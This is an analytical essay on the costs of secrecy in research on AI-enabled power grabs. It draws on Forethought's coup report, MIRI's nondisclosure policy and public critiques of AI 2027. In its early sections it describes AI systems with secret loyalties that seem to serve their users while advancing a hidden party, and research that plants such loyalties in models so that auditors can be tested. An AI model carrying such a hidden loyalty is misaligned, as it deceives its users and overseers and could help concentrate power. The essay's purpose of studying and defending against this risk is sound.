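# The costs of secrecy in research on AI-enabled power grabs

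## What researchers withhold about AI-enabled power grabs, and why

An AI-enabled power grab is the seizure of political control by a person or small group using advanced AI. A small research field studies how one could happen and what might prevent it. It also studies entrenchment, the use of AI to make a concentration of power hard or impossible to reverse. This work requires thinking through how a power grab might go, and the people best placed to attempt one can read the results. Some researchers therefore leave parts of their findings unpublished, share them only with people they trust, or decline to study certain questions at all.

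### The field and its main report

Much of the discussion starts from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. Tom Davidson and two co-authors assess the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to stage a coup, including in an established democracy, and recommend countermeasures to AI developers and governments. They worry most about the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

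Their argument begins from the fact that even a dictator needs other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can sit on an order, and this spreads power around. AI systems good enough to do those people's jobs would remove the check. The authors have in mind AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025, better than top human experts at things like weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Given AI of that kind, they see three risk factors:

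- Leaders of institutions could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal to them alone.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties, which means that they appear to serve their users while advancing the interests of someone hidden.
- A few people could keep the most powerful AI capabilities to themselves.

Secret loyalties have since become a technical research topic. Formation Research, a small organisation that Alfie Lamerton started, plants secret loyalties in AI models and tests whether auditors can find them. According to Lamerton's *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties*, the first project began when Lamerton visited Forethought with a pilot plan and learned that people there were already looking for someone to do that work.

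In a field this small, researchers can settle a lot in conversation. In 2025 *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, put the field at a few dozen people in a handful of organisations, with fewer working on it full-time. By 2026 the full-time number was perhaps a dozen. These are insiders' rough counts, and they depend on whether one includes the many lawyers, officials and political scientists who work on ordinary concentrations of power. Funding has started to arrive. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of one public grant round on the subject, worth $4 million. The following year Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* invited applications in twelve areas, with typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year.

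### Information hazards and secrecy norms

Researchers in this field usually withhold something because it may be an information hazard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards* defines this as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or let someone cause it. The definition excludes harm from false information, so anyone who calls a finding an information hazard assumes that it is correct, which is a lot to assume if only a few people have checked it.

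Bostrom distinguishes several ways information can cause harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many known facts matter. Strategic writing about power grabs, if it is hazardous, is mostly an idea or attention hazard. Technical work on secret loyalties is closer to a data hazard, since working instructions for planting one would help someone who wanted to do so.

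Reading notes compiled by Nonlinear, an incubator for projects aimed at the long-term future, give two tests for judging how bad an information hazard is. Potency is how many people the information could affect, how badly, and for how long. Counterfactual rarity is how far other people lack the information and are unlikely to work it out soon. If information is potent but common, the notes suggest controlling what people do with it. Controlling the information itself makes sense only if it is also rare. A successful power grab would affect at least a whole country, so potency is high. Rarity is much less clear. Coups already have a large literature, and a long public treatment of the AI version has been available since April 2025. Detailed knowledge of a particular weakness in a particular institution may still be rare.

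A secrecy norm is a shared expectation, written or not, that people should not publish or openly discuss certain findings. It differs from legal classification, in which an authorised government official marks a document, rules limit who may see it, and a leaker can go to prison. It also differs from ordinary confidentiality, which protects a person or a relationship, as when a researcher promises an interviewee anonymity or a referee keeps quiet about a manuscript. Trade secrecy is different again, because the law protects information whose commercial value depends on competitors not having it, provided the firm takes reasonable steps to guard it. A secrecy norm among researchers has no statute or contract behind it. Someone who breaks it may lose standing, invitations or a grant, and someone who thinks it is mistaken cannot challenge it in court.

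Inside AI companies, the same fact about a model can be both a hazard and a trade secret. This allows pretextual secrecy, in which people cite danger as the reason for withholding information but withhold it for another reason, such as reputation or commercial advantage.

It also matters whether a secret is shallow, meaning outsiders know that something is missing, or deep, meaning they don't. If authors remove a method from a paper and say so in a note, the secret is shallow, but if they never write the paper, it is probably deep.

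### Degrees of withholding

From most to least drastic, researchers can decline to study a question, study it without writing anything down, circulate a document privately, publish with parts left out, or publish in softened language. Some of the best examples come from work on subjects other than power grabs.

The clearest case of declining to study a question comes from biosecurity. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on preventing pandemics, asks people not to try to come up with new threats of the worst kind, or even think about how it could be done. If nobody has had an idea, nobody can leak it. Florian Dorner, commenting in Nonlinear's notes, thought this a good rule for most people but worried that if everyone followed it, the only people thinking about such threats would be those who want to bring them about, and defenders could have enormous blind spots.

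Unwritten findings are hard to document, but Lamerton's *Here Are The Pathways* gives an example of ideas that went unwritten for a time. Lamerton spent about a year thinking about how a society could get locked into a bad state, then posted a rough write-up because the ideas, which had until then been in one person's head, "should be public". Nothing suggests that danger caused the delay, and lack of time seems a likelier reason. But during that year, an outsider could not have told whether Lamerton thought the ideas too dangerous to write down or hadn't got round to it.

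Private circulation means sharing a document with chosen readers instead of publishing it. Sending colleagues a draft before publication is normal and doesn't count. An extreme version again comes from SecureDNA, a biosecurity project concerned with the misuse of synthetic DNA. It proposed a deliberately deep secret, in which only the discoverers of a dangerous piece of information, and maybe a couple of other experts, would even know that anyone considers it dangerous. In technical AI safety, some people have argued more broadly that trusted researchers should share research results about AI only with each other, because AI companies would use them to move faster. Either way, somebody has to pick the readers. Corey Wood, who did the research for Nonlinear's notes, asked how to do that, and the notes don't include an answer.

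*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon et al., 2026) proposes, among other things, that researchers build "model organisms", AI models with a planted loyalty that others can study as biologists study fruit flies. A reader objected that this looked like a very dual-use technology, one that could serve attackers as well as defenders. One co-author, speaking only for themselves, agreed and suggested building the models and reporting the studies of them, but not describing how the models were made. The co-author argued that defences need to mature before real attacks arrive, and that there is no better way to achieve this than testing them on artificial cases.

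Releasing a model while withholding the recipe for making it is a sensible compromise, but it has a drawback that is easy to miss. A second laboratory can examine the released model but cannot make its own to see whether the result holds. The agenda asks for reproducible models and for their release as shared infrastructure, under "responsible disclosure standards" that it leaves for others to work out.

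Softening the language withholds the least information. 80,000 Hours recommends less adversarial wording, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs", which it calls spicier. But "power concentration" is also a broader term that covers economic forces as well as deliberate seizures of power, so an author who uses it isn't necessarily softening anything.

### The case for caution

80,000 Hours ranks AI-enabled power concentration among the world's most pressing problems. It also calls work on the problem a bit of a minefield and describes three ways the work could backfire.

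Research on AI-enabled power grabs could provoke opposition. Those who stand to gain from concentrated power are mostly powerful already, and they can learn from a public campaign which safeguard to fight. The research could also give power-seekers ideas by working out and publicising how a small group could end up in control. Finally, it could start a race for power, because if people think everyone else is trying to consolidate power, seizing it first starts to look like self-defence, even to those who would have preferred that nobody tried.

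Detailed threat-modelling, which means working out how an attack would succeed, is easier to misuse than work on safeguards such as transparency measures or audits of AI models. An account of where an institution is weakest helps attackers as much as defenders, whereas an audit mostly helps people who want to catch a compromised model. But even safeguards can carry risks. Longview Philanthropy warns applicants that tools for checking the integrity of AI models could become a means for states to control how companies train them. Researchers still have a reason to prefer work on safeguards and to be more careful with threat models.

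Several arguments that Nonlinear collected, mostly from debates about biological risk, make the case stronger:

- Disclosure is irreversible. A researcher who keeps quiet can publish next year, but nobody can unpublish.
- The general idea may be most of the danger. Seeing that something is possible in principle can be harder than carrying it out afterwards, so leaving out the technical details may not help much.
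- Bad actors are not all masterminds. An insight that looks obvious to a specialist may never occur to someone who would happily pick it up from a specialist's paper.

The notes also mention the poisoning of Tylenol capsules, which had long been feasible and then happened repeatedly once the idea got publicity. The case illustrates how an idea can be available for years without occurring to the people who would act on it. But it is a single anecdote about a crime that one person can commit with few resources, so it is weak evidence about coups.

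A head of state or the chief executive of an AI company probably doesn't need a think tank's help to imagine having more power, but they may need help to spot a specific opportunity to get it. *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests that leaders might contemplate seizing power only when they have a clear opportunity. The paper offers this as a reason for optimism, since safeguards could stop such opportunities from arising. But if the suggestion is right, it is also a reason for researchers to be careful about describing an opportunity before anyone has closed it.

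The norm in computer security is not to publicise a flaw until a fix exists. Applying that norm to power grabs would keep researchers silent for a long time. 80,000 Hours concedes that nobody knows yet which interventions work, because so few people have tried any. And many of the fixes that Forethought proposes are laws, procurement rules and limits on what officials may do with AI. Legislators are unlikely to adopt these without some public account of the danger.

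The three backfire routes also call for different kinds of restraint. Leaving out operational detail makes research less likely to give people ideas, but does very little to keep it from provoking opposition or starting a scramble, because both depend on how prominent the subject is and what people believe about one another. Someone worried mainly about a scramble would want more restrained language or less publicity, and could publish every technical detail in an obscure journal without making a scramble much more likely. "It might backfire" is therefore not enough reason to withhold a particular finding unless the researcher says which route they have in mind.

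### What the field actually does

Even so, the field's most prominent publication is remarkably open. Forethought put *AI-Enabled Coups* on its website in full, including a chapter on concrete paths to a coup and fictional scenarios that illustrate the risk factors. Davidson posted the summary on a public forum as *AI-enabled coups* and recorded a podcast about it with 80,000 Hours. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes its list of paths as not exhaustive, but that could reflect caution, lack of space, or the limits of what the authors had thought of. Kwon and colleagues were similarly open about where existing defences against secret loyalties fall short.

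Written rules about what to hold back are scarce. Neither Forethought nor Formation Research appears to have published one. Lamerton describes Formation Research's plans to turn its results into measures for AI companies and governments to adopt, but gives no rule about what the public will see.

Longview's call for proposals comes closest to a policy. Applicants must consider how others could misuse their outputs, and Longview counts this in its assessment. For-profit grantees must also release what they produce publicly, for free and within a reasonable time, before using it themselves, unless there are "legitimate national/public security concerns". This clause seems to exist mainly to keep charitable money from becoming private profit, but it also makes openness the default for those grantees. The call doesn't specify who decides whether a concern is legitimate. That person would be a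 gatekeeper, deciding whether a finding is released and who can see it.

Apart Research, an organiser of research hackathons at the edge of the field, has made a more explicit commitment. It stated in *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*, a hackathon announcement, that it follows a Responsible Disclosure Policy for all its events and research dissemination. In July 2026 it ran the *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* with Formation Research, so at least one event on AI-enabled power grabs presumably took place under a written policy.

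Otherwise, the norms seem informal, consisting of individual judgement, conversations between colleagues and the occasional comment under a blog post. That makes it hard for them to meet what philosophers call the publicity condition, which requires a rule permitting secrecy to be open to public knowledge and criticism, because outsiders can't easily criticise a rule that nobody has written down. The informality is also a little awkward for a field whose recommendations rely so heavily on transparency from AI companies and governments.

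Outsiders can't estimate how much researchers withhold about AI-enabled power grabs, because published work shows only what researchers were willing to print. They could be withholding a lot, or only a few paragraphs. Nonlinear's notes describe the same difficulty in research on censorship, where successful censorship leaves no trace and so only the failures make the news.

Even a modest amount of withholding could do harm in four ways. First, mistakes may survive because critics never see the work. This is an epistemic cost, a loss in how accurate, well tested or widely understood a body of knowledge is. Second, unaccountable gatekeepers may make decisions that lack legitimacy, the quality that gives people affected by a decision good reason to accept it even when they disagree. Third, outsiders who learn that something is missing may suspect that the researchers are protecting someone.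 Fourth, newcomers and critics may stay away, some because they can't get the material and others because of a chilling effect, in which people avoid permissible work or speech for fear of disapproval or of doing harm.

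## How mistakes survive when critics cannot read the work

The argument that secrecy protects mistakes is short:

1. Authors miss some of their own errors.
2. Readers who know different things catch some of the errors that the authors miss.
3. Withholding the work takes most of those readers away.
4. So withheld work is less reliable than the same work would have been if the authors had published it.

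Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second holds only if some readers know something the authors don't and read closely enough to use it. Ten people who trained together and talk every week may all miss the same thing. The third is a matter of degree. An unwritten finding has no readers, a privately circulated one has a few, and a paper with one paragraph removed loses only the checks on that paragraph.

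The conclusion compares published and withheld versions of the same work, but secrecy may also change the work researchers do. Researchers who expect to publish may pick safer topics, or spend months on presentation instead of research. If secrecy helps people think, withheld work might start out better and stay better even though fewer people correct it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, argued roughly this when it made most of its research private in 2018.

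### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose ten insiders read a paper with one serious flaw, and each has an independent 5% chance of spotting it. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them spots it.

Now suppose the authors publish, and 200 outsiders read the paper, each with a 1% chance of finding the flaw. If the 10 insiders each have a 5% chance, the chance that everyone misses it is 0.95^10 × 0.99^200, or about 8%, so someone finds it 92% of the time. Publishing helps even though each outsider is much less likely than an insider to find the flaw, because there are so many more outsiders.

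Assuming that insiders miss flaws independently of one another overstates their chance of finding one. If there is a 50% chance that they all share a blind spot that hides the flaw completely, their chance of finding it falls from 40% to 20%. Outsiders who don't share the blind spot make up for most of this loss.

| Who reads the paper | Chance of finding the flaw | The same, if insiders have a 50% chance of a shared blind spot |
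|---|---|---|
| 10 insiders | 40% | 20% |
| 20 insiders | 64% | 32% |
| 10 insiders and 10 equally able outsiders | 64% | 52% |
| 10 insiders and 20 casual outsiders | 51% | 35% |
| 10 insiders and 200 casual outsiders | 92% | 89% |

Many papers would be lucky to get twenty readers who look for flaws, let alone 200, and publication then helps much less. Outsiders can also share blind spots, and some of their objections will be wrong. If each of the 200 also had a 5% chance of objecting to something that was fine, the authors would have about ten mistaken objections to work through. These numbers are made up, but they show that publication helps most when the insiders are few and alike, which is a fair description of research on AI-enabled power grabs.

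### Dangerous ideas that nobody checks

In 2023, the AI researcher Beren Millidge described how secrecy goes wrong in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Millidge entered the field sympathetic to keeping dangerous ideas secret but changed position after watching people do it. Millidge still thinks that someone who discovers how to train models a hundred times faster should generally keep quiet, but objects that people call ideas dangerous far too readily.

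Millidge describes what happens when someone has an idea for making AI more capable, decides it is an information hazard and doesn't share it. Nobody can then tell them if it fails for an obvious reason. They also rarely do a proper literature search. This can be rational, because the search is tedious and there is little point in finding out whether an idea is new if you have already decided not to pursue it. Usually they don't run the experiment either, since that takes effort and colleagues may frown on it as work that advances AI capabilities. Skipping the experiment is a serious omission in machine learning, because plenty of clever ideas don't work, or work on a small model and fail on a large one.

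Millidge recalls many occasions on which people talked about a supposedly very dangerous idea and, when they finally shared it, it had been in the public literature for years. Others had tried it with mixed results, which was why it wasn't better known. Even a real gap in the literature proves little, because researchers rarely publish failures, and what looks like untouched ground may be a place where several doctoral students tried something and gave up. (Openness as academics practise it doesn't fix that one.)

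People who never test the ideas they consider dangerous come to believe that such ideas are easy to have, so they are more likely to see the next one as dangerous and leave it untested too. The status that comes from claiming to have dangerous ideas makes this worse. Millidge therefore wants strong evidence before anyone calls an idea dangerous, including evidence that it works on real systems at scale and that the field doesn't already know it.

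Millidge's account is one person's recollection, without a count of cases. The sample is biased because Millidge could judge only the ideas that people eventually shared. People presumably share harmless ideas more readily, so Millidge may never have heard the dangerous ones. Secrecy also isn't directly to blame for all of the failures. A researcher can search the literature and run an experiment without telling anyone the result. Researchers skip these checks because they have already decided that the idea is too dangerous to touch. A group that wanted to keep secrets responsibly could require both checks.

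Outside criticism is harder to replace, and without it the reasoning for withholding a finding becomes circular. A finding has to be correct to count as an information hazard, and researchers normally check this by showing the finding to people who might refute it. A researcher who withholds a finding as hazardous rules out that check, so the decision rests on the researcher's own confidence that the finding is correct.

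The expected harm from publishing a finding is roughly the probability that it is correct multiplied by the harm it would do if correct. Suppose a researcher puts that probability at 90%, when only 20% of similar ideas hold up. The researcher then overestimates the expected harm by a factor of four and a half. If the researcher therefore keeps the finding secret, the people most likely to point out the mistake cannot read it.

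For power grabs the formula is too simple, because false findings can hurt people too. An unworkable plan for a coup might still persuade somebody to try it, and failed coups kill people. A mistaken account of how a power grab would unfold can also lead defenders to guard the wrong institution. Someone may notice the mistake if the account is public, but if only a few funders and AI companies have read it, they may act on it for years.

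### Political claims are harder to test

Millidge was writing about technical ideas, which people can test by running code. Some research on power grabs can be tested in a similar way. If someone claims that an audit can detect a secret loyalty in an AI model, another group can plant one and check whether the audit finds it. But researchers can't test an account of a coup by staging one.

When research involves no experiments, criticism from well-informed readers is nearly the only check on it, so losing those readers does more harm. But their criticism is also less conclusive. An engineer can show that a training trick fails, while a political scientist who doubts that a general would obey a particular order can only give reasons, and the author may reasonably disagree. Each reader is probably less likely to expose a flaw than in technical work, and it is harder to tell when a reader has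 done so.

Much political analysis consists of ordinary facts that specialists can check. Forethought argues that controlling a fraction of a country's forces might be enough for a coup, and claims that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could stop other forces from intervening. A military historian can check how often that happened and in what sort of country. A lawyer can check who has the authority to sign an order. Someone who has worked in a ministry may know that such an order has to pass through an office the author has never heard of. Details like these can determine whether a scenario is plausible, and AI researchers mostly don't know them.

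Researchers may well rediscover known ideas more often in this kind of work than in machine learning, because few AI researchers know the literature on coups well. Someone who thinks of a route to power, finds it alarming and doesn't look it up may be keeping secret a plan that is already in the textbooks. The plan may also have failed every time anyone tried it.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

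MIRI does technical research on how to keep AI systems smarter than humans from causing a catastrophe, and it hasn't specialised in coups. But few organisations near this field have closed off their research so deliberately or written so much about doing it.

MIRI announced in its *2018 Update* (2018) that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default" from then on. Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific expected safety benefit.

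Danger was one of several reasons Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, gave for its secrecy. MIRI was looking for basic concepts, and Soares thought it very hard to predict what else such concepts might make possible. Interval arithmetic, a method of calculating with upper and lower bounds, doesn't make computers faster, so its discoverer could safely tell everyone. Probability theory by itself can't classify a picture of a cat, but it was central to how people discovered modern machine learning. MIRI couldn't know in advance whether its own ideas would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

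The other reasons concerned productivity. Soares compared the research to Faraday's journals, which most scientists could safely ignore until Maxwell turned the ideas into equations. Explaining half-formed thoughts to outsiders takes time, and Soares believed it had done them little good so far. Researchers who worried about where an idea might lead also tended to avoid thinking about it. They reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely at closed retreats, where they knew that nothing would leave the room.

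If those reports are right, secrecy changed which ideas people had, so comparing withheld work with a published version of the same work leaves out part of secrecy's benefit. But the reports only describe how free people felt. People who think freely can still make mistakes, and when their work is secret, fewer people see it who might notice.

MIRI listed several costs of secrecy, including fewer insights and less feedback from visitors, remote scholars and researchers elsewhere, as well as trouble recruiting and fundraising. It planned to work on the recruitment problem, but said most of the other costs, including the lost feedback, would "probably be paid in full".

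Some outsiders liked the decision. A commenter on the forum post *On MIRI's new research directions* found it sensible because it would help researchers focus. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, who thought the decision was useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences.

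Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the non-public project that had seemed most exciting, one of several begun in 2017, had "largely failed". MIRI had been looking for new foundations for AI that people could reliably align, without relying on the training methods behind current systems. Neither Soares nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus. Soares was unsure whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too difficult, or the underlying theory was flawed. Some of the staff left, and others stayed to try to rescue the work.

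Outside specialists could have helped to tell those three explanations apart. One might have pointed out in 2018 that the theory was flawed, or in 2020 that the theory was fine but the implementation was poor. But the announcement described the project in only a few sentences, far too few to check, so researchers elsewhere couldn't learn much from the failure either. MIRI does deserve credit for announcing the failure, because an organisation that keeps its research private can drop a project without anyone outside knowing.

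Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described the early secrecy in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), which also covers the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely connected organisation that ran workshops on reasoning. Taylor recalls that many colleagues had secret projects and that researchers were told not even to ask one another what they were working on. They were supposed to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. People also discouraged Taylor from publishing a blog post that estimated when advanced AI would arrive, arguing that serious discussion of the question would make it arrive sooner.

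If Taylor's account is accurate, the rules kept the work from colleagues as well as strangers. In the invented example above, if only two of the ten insiders may read the paper, their chance of finding the flaw falls from 40% to about 10%. In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor adds that the secrecy rules hid the information anyone would have needed to judge whether the rules were necessary. This is the same circularity as before, applied to a whole policy.

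Readers disputed much of what Taylor wrote. The first post is largely about mental-health crises among people around the two organisations, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that Taylor had left out the influence of a social circle centred on a former head of MIRI. His objection affects how far to trust Taylor's explanation of the crises, but it has little bearing on whether researchers could ask each other about their work. In *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, the comment thread under the follow-up, a reply apparently from Soares described many of the claims as "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". Taylor had also left more than a year before MIRI announced its policy, so couldn't describe how it worked in later years.

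Commenters disagreed about the rule. One thought it made no sense to stop MIRI's researchers from talking to each other, because they were the people who understood the danger and needed to be as productive as possible. Another replied that armies and intelligence agencies routinely tell people only what they need to know, since even trustworthy people sometimes let things slip. Restricting information this way does limit leaks, but it also leaves fewer people who can notice a mistake.

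Taylor doubted that MIRI's private research was as good as its earlier public work, but acknowledged that disillusionment might be biasing that judgement. Taylor learned almost nothing about the secret projects while working there, so the judgement is little more than an impression.

A single case without a comparison can't show that secrecy caused the project to fail. Ambitious theoretical research often fails when done openly too, and MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most of other people's alignment proposals. MIRI did publish some research in the same period, but that work can't serve as the comparison because MIRI chose what to publish and described it as unrepresentative of the rest.

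The case supports a more limited conclusion. MIRI had thought hard about secrecy and expected to lose outside feedback, and after three years it couldn't say why its favourite project had failed. The case is also slight evidence against the hope that secrecy would bring important insights faster, since slow progress was part of the reason MIRI gave up. MIRI could produce better evidence fairly easily by showing the abandoned work to a few outside specialists. If they found the flaw within a month, that would count strongly in favour of openness, and if the failure puzzled them as much as it puzzled Soares, that would count against it.

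### Work that strangers corrected in public

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes human experts within a few years. More than a hundred people had given feedback on it before publication. The group also published the model behind its dates, which estimated when AI could do the work of the best human programmers. One method was to extend the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person.

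In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger called titotal, who has a background in computational physics, published a long critique of that model. It criticized, among other things, a version of the trend in which each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, the next ones take 0.9T, 0.81T and so on. The endless series adds up to 10T months, after which the task length is infinite, however short it was at the start. The blogger argued that the model's authors had given little justification for this curve and that it fitted past data badly. A graph the authors had shared didn't show the curve that the model used.

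Two of the authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, responded in public. They accepted several mistakes, promised to fix most of them and awarded titotal $500 in thanks. They didn't accept that the critique overturned their main conclusion, that AI might well match the best programmers by 2027. At first they expected the corrections to have little effect on their median date, but Lifland later said the effect might be significant. At the end of 2025 the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding several years later than the old one. The group attributed most of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research in the meantime.

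The critique doesn't explain the whole revision, and the faults it found in the model don't show that the model's date is wrong. But a stranger with relevant training found problems that remained after feedback from a hundred people. Many of them had probably read the story but not the code, which is a common weakness of review by invitation. Anyone can also check who conceded what.

Readers took more than two months to find the errors in *AI 2027*'s quantitative model, although it was one of the most widely read documents about AI in 2025. Most papers get much less attention, and some published errors are never found because no reader has the patience to look for them. A quantitative model is also easier to check than a political argument, so *AI 2027* was a favourable test of openness.

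The comments under Davidson's forum post about *AI-Enabled Coups* contain a more ordinary example of a reader questioning published work. AI companies sometimes train a "helpful-only" model, which follows any instruction without refusing. Such a model would be useful to somebody planning a coup, so Forethought recommends information security strong enough to stop even senior executives from getting unauthorised access to one. Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, asked why companies should train such a model at all. If they built in good values early enough, there might never be a version that would help with every request. Within a day Davidson agreed that this was plausible. He thought companies could probably manage with models that are useful internally but still have limits, and could make an unguarded version when a test required one, then delete it.

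That exchange took almost no effort and improved a safeguard, since a model that doesn't exist doesn't need to be guarded. The improvement was modest, and Steiner works in a neighbouring field, so the exchange is weak evidence of what complete outsiders would contribute.

Another reader found a gap in Davidson's reasoning. The post claimed that even if a takeover by humans were only a tenth as bad as a takeover by AI, the case for working to prevent coups would still be strong, because so few people do. The reader replied that this doesn't follow if a human takeover would prevent an AI takeover, since someone who thought an AI takeover more than 10% likely might then even welcome the coup. The reply to this granted that the claim had assumed that work against coups doesn't change the risk of an AI takeover. It then went through the proposed safeguards and argued that most of them, such as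 audits and protection against tampering, should reduce both risks, but that opposing a single centralised AI project might reduce one and increase the other. This argument is better than the one in the post, and it warns readers about a trade-off that the original claim had hidden.

Other comments were less useful. One recommended strong cyber defences, which were already among the report's proposals, and another was a joke about overthrowing the government. But a third, which took no technical knowledge to think of, raised the awkward possibility that leaders who take the warning seriously will respond by putting their own allies in charge of supervising AI companies.

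### Whether private review is enough

Someone who favours secrecy could reply that none of this requires publication, because authors can get most of the criticism from carefully chosen reviewers with much less risk of a leak. *AI-Enabled Coups* went through this kind of review before it came out. Forethought thanks 38 people by name for comments and criticisms, as well as "many other reviewers".

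Private reviewers are competent, have agreed to read the work, and can be franker than they would be in public. A serving officer or civil servant may be willing to discuss the weaknesses of their own institution only if nobody will quote them. On the invented numbers above, 38 insiders would find the flaw 86% of the time, close to the 92% for open publication. But if there is a 50% chance that the insiders share a blind spot, they would find the flaw only 43% of the time, and adding more insiders could never raise that above 50%. A long list of reviewers is therefore reassuring only if they know different things.

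Forethought's list is fairly strong on coups. It includes at least two political scientists who have studied them, Erica De Bruin and Taeko Hiroi. Robert Kaufman is probably the political scientist of that name who writes about how democracies decay. So the authors did look outside their own field for people who knew the subject.

Most of the other recognisable names, including Lifland and Kokotajlo, come from AI policy, AI forecasting, philosophy or effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and supplies much of the money and staff in AI safety. Two of the report's authors did most of the research while working at Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in that movement, and Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky is among the reviewers. These people often criticise each other sharply, but they have read many of the same things, and most of them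 already believe that extremely powerful AI could arrive soon. If that belief is wrong, or leads people to neglect something less dramatic, they are not the group most likely to notice.

None of the recognisable names on the list belongs to a military commander, a judge or a career civil servant, who are among the people who would have to carry out a power grab or refuse to. Some may be there, since the list gives no job titles. A colonel who has had to decide whether to obey an unlawful order could probably say a lot about how refusal works in practice and which parts of it a machine would actually replace.

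Readers also can't see what the reviewers objected to or what the authors changed in response. Forethought says the report doesn't represent the reviewers' views, so a listed reviewer may have thought a whole chapter was wrong.

These problems do little harm to *AI-Enabled Coups* because Forethought published it, so even people the authors hadn't thought to ask could comment. If a document only circulates privately, the invited reviewers are the last people who can object. Millidge also worries that if such work were left to a small trusted group, requests to assess supposedly dangerous ideas would soon overwhelm the group.

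Authors with good reason to keep something private can still choose reviewers unlike themselves. In the table above, when the insiders may share a blind spot, adding ten more insiders raises the chance of finding the flaw from 20% to 32%, while adding ten equally able outsiders raises it to 52%. It is hard to know whom to ask, because insiders who share a blind spot also can't tell which kind of expert would see the problem.

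## Who decides that a finding is too dangerous to publish

In research on AI-enabled power grabs, the author usually decides whether the public may see the work at all, and must do so before anyone picks reviewers. But an employer or funder may have a say, senior colleagues may give advice that is hard to ignore, and an AI company or a government may control information that the author needs.

| Gatekeeper | What it knows | What it can gain or lose | To whom it answers |
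|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The finding, in more detail than anyone else | Credit for a publication, blame for misuse | Employer and funder |
| Employer | The finding and the organisation's other plans | Reputation, access to officials and companies | Its board and donors |
| Funder | The proposal, the results, and what other grantees are doing | Reputation, influence over the field | Its donors |
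| Senior colleagues | Often only a summary or a draft | A name for good judgement | Nobody, formally |
| AI company | Its own models and security | Commercial advantage, embarrassment, new regulation | Its board, investors and regulators |
| Government | Intelligence about threats | National security, exposure of its own weaknesses | Courts, legislators and voters, if they find out |

The incentives in the table are inferences from each role, because records of actual decisions in this field are hard to find. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of AI companies, universities and civil-society groups, lists pressures both to publish and to withhold. Researchers need publications for their careers, and a company can gain reputation or market power by releasing its work. But it is tempting to withhold harmless research to be safe, and a company can gain an edge over its competitors by keeping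 an advance secret.

Senior colleagues' influence over publication is easy to overlook because formally they only give advice. But an early-career researcher may find it hard to publish after two respected people have advised against it, especially if one of them might later assess the researcher's grant application, which is plausible in a field of a few dozen people. An adviser may have thought about the question for only twenty minutes and has no duty to put the advice in writing.

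AI companies and governments know the most about some of the dangers, but they have the worst conflict of interest, because their leaders are the people Forethought worries about most. If a company asks a researcher not to publish a weakness in its controls on its own executives, the researcher may be unable to tell whether the company is protecting the public until it can fix the weakness or protecting the executives. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) called for established procedures for release decisions, partly so that laboratories couldn't cite misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

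A government's formal power to stop publication can be narrow. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012) reports that the US federal government bars publication of fundamental research only by classifying it. If the research is unclassified, officials mostly have to ask researchers not to publish it.

### Why these decisions are hard to challenge

Critics need to see a finding to judge whether a gatekeeper was right to withhold it, but showing it to them partly defeats the purpose of keeping it secret. If they can't see it, they can only argue about a description of it, and if they don't know it exists, they can't challenge the decision at all.

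The harm from wrongly withholding a finding is also harder to see than the harm from publishing a dangerous one. If someone misuses a published paper, people can point to the harm and to the name on the paper. But an official who would have used a harmless paper to fix a procedure doesn't know it exists, so nobody complains that it was withheld.

A gatekeeper who expects more blame for misuse than for withholding a useful finding will keep too much secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a finding would bring society 10 units of benefit and that misuse would do 1,000 units of harm. Publication is worthwhile if the chance of misuse is below 10/1,000, or 1%. But if the gatekeeper expects the full blame for misuse and feels only a tenth of the loss when a useful finding stays secret, publication is worthwhile for the gatekeeper only below 1/1,000, or 0.1%. Even an honest gatekeeper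 who estimates the risks perfectly will then withhold every finding with a risk between 0.1% and 1%, although society would benefit from its publication.

The category of "hazardous" findings could grow for reasons beyond excessive caution. Gatekeepers learn from mistakes, but they hear mostly about harmful releases, so they learn to be stricter. Decisions also set precedents. Once a group has withheld one account of a weak institution, releasing a slightly milder one would seem inconsistent. People who are unsure where the line is may start avoiding the whole topic, since even explaining what makes a finding dangerous could reveal part of it.

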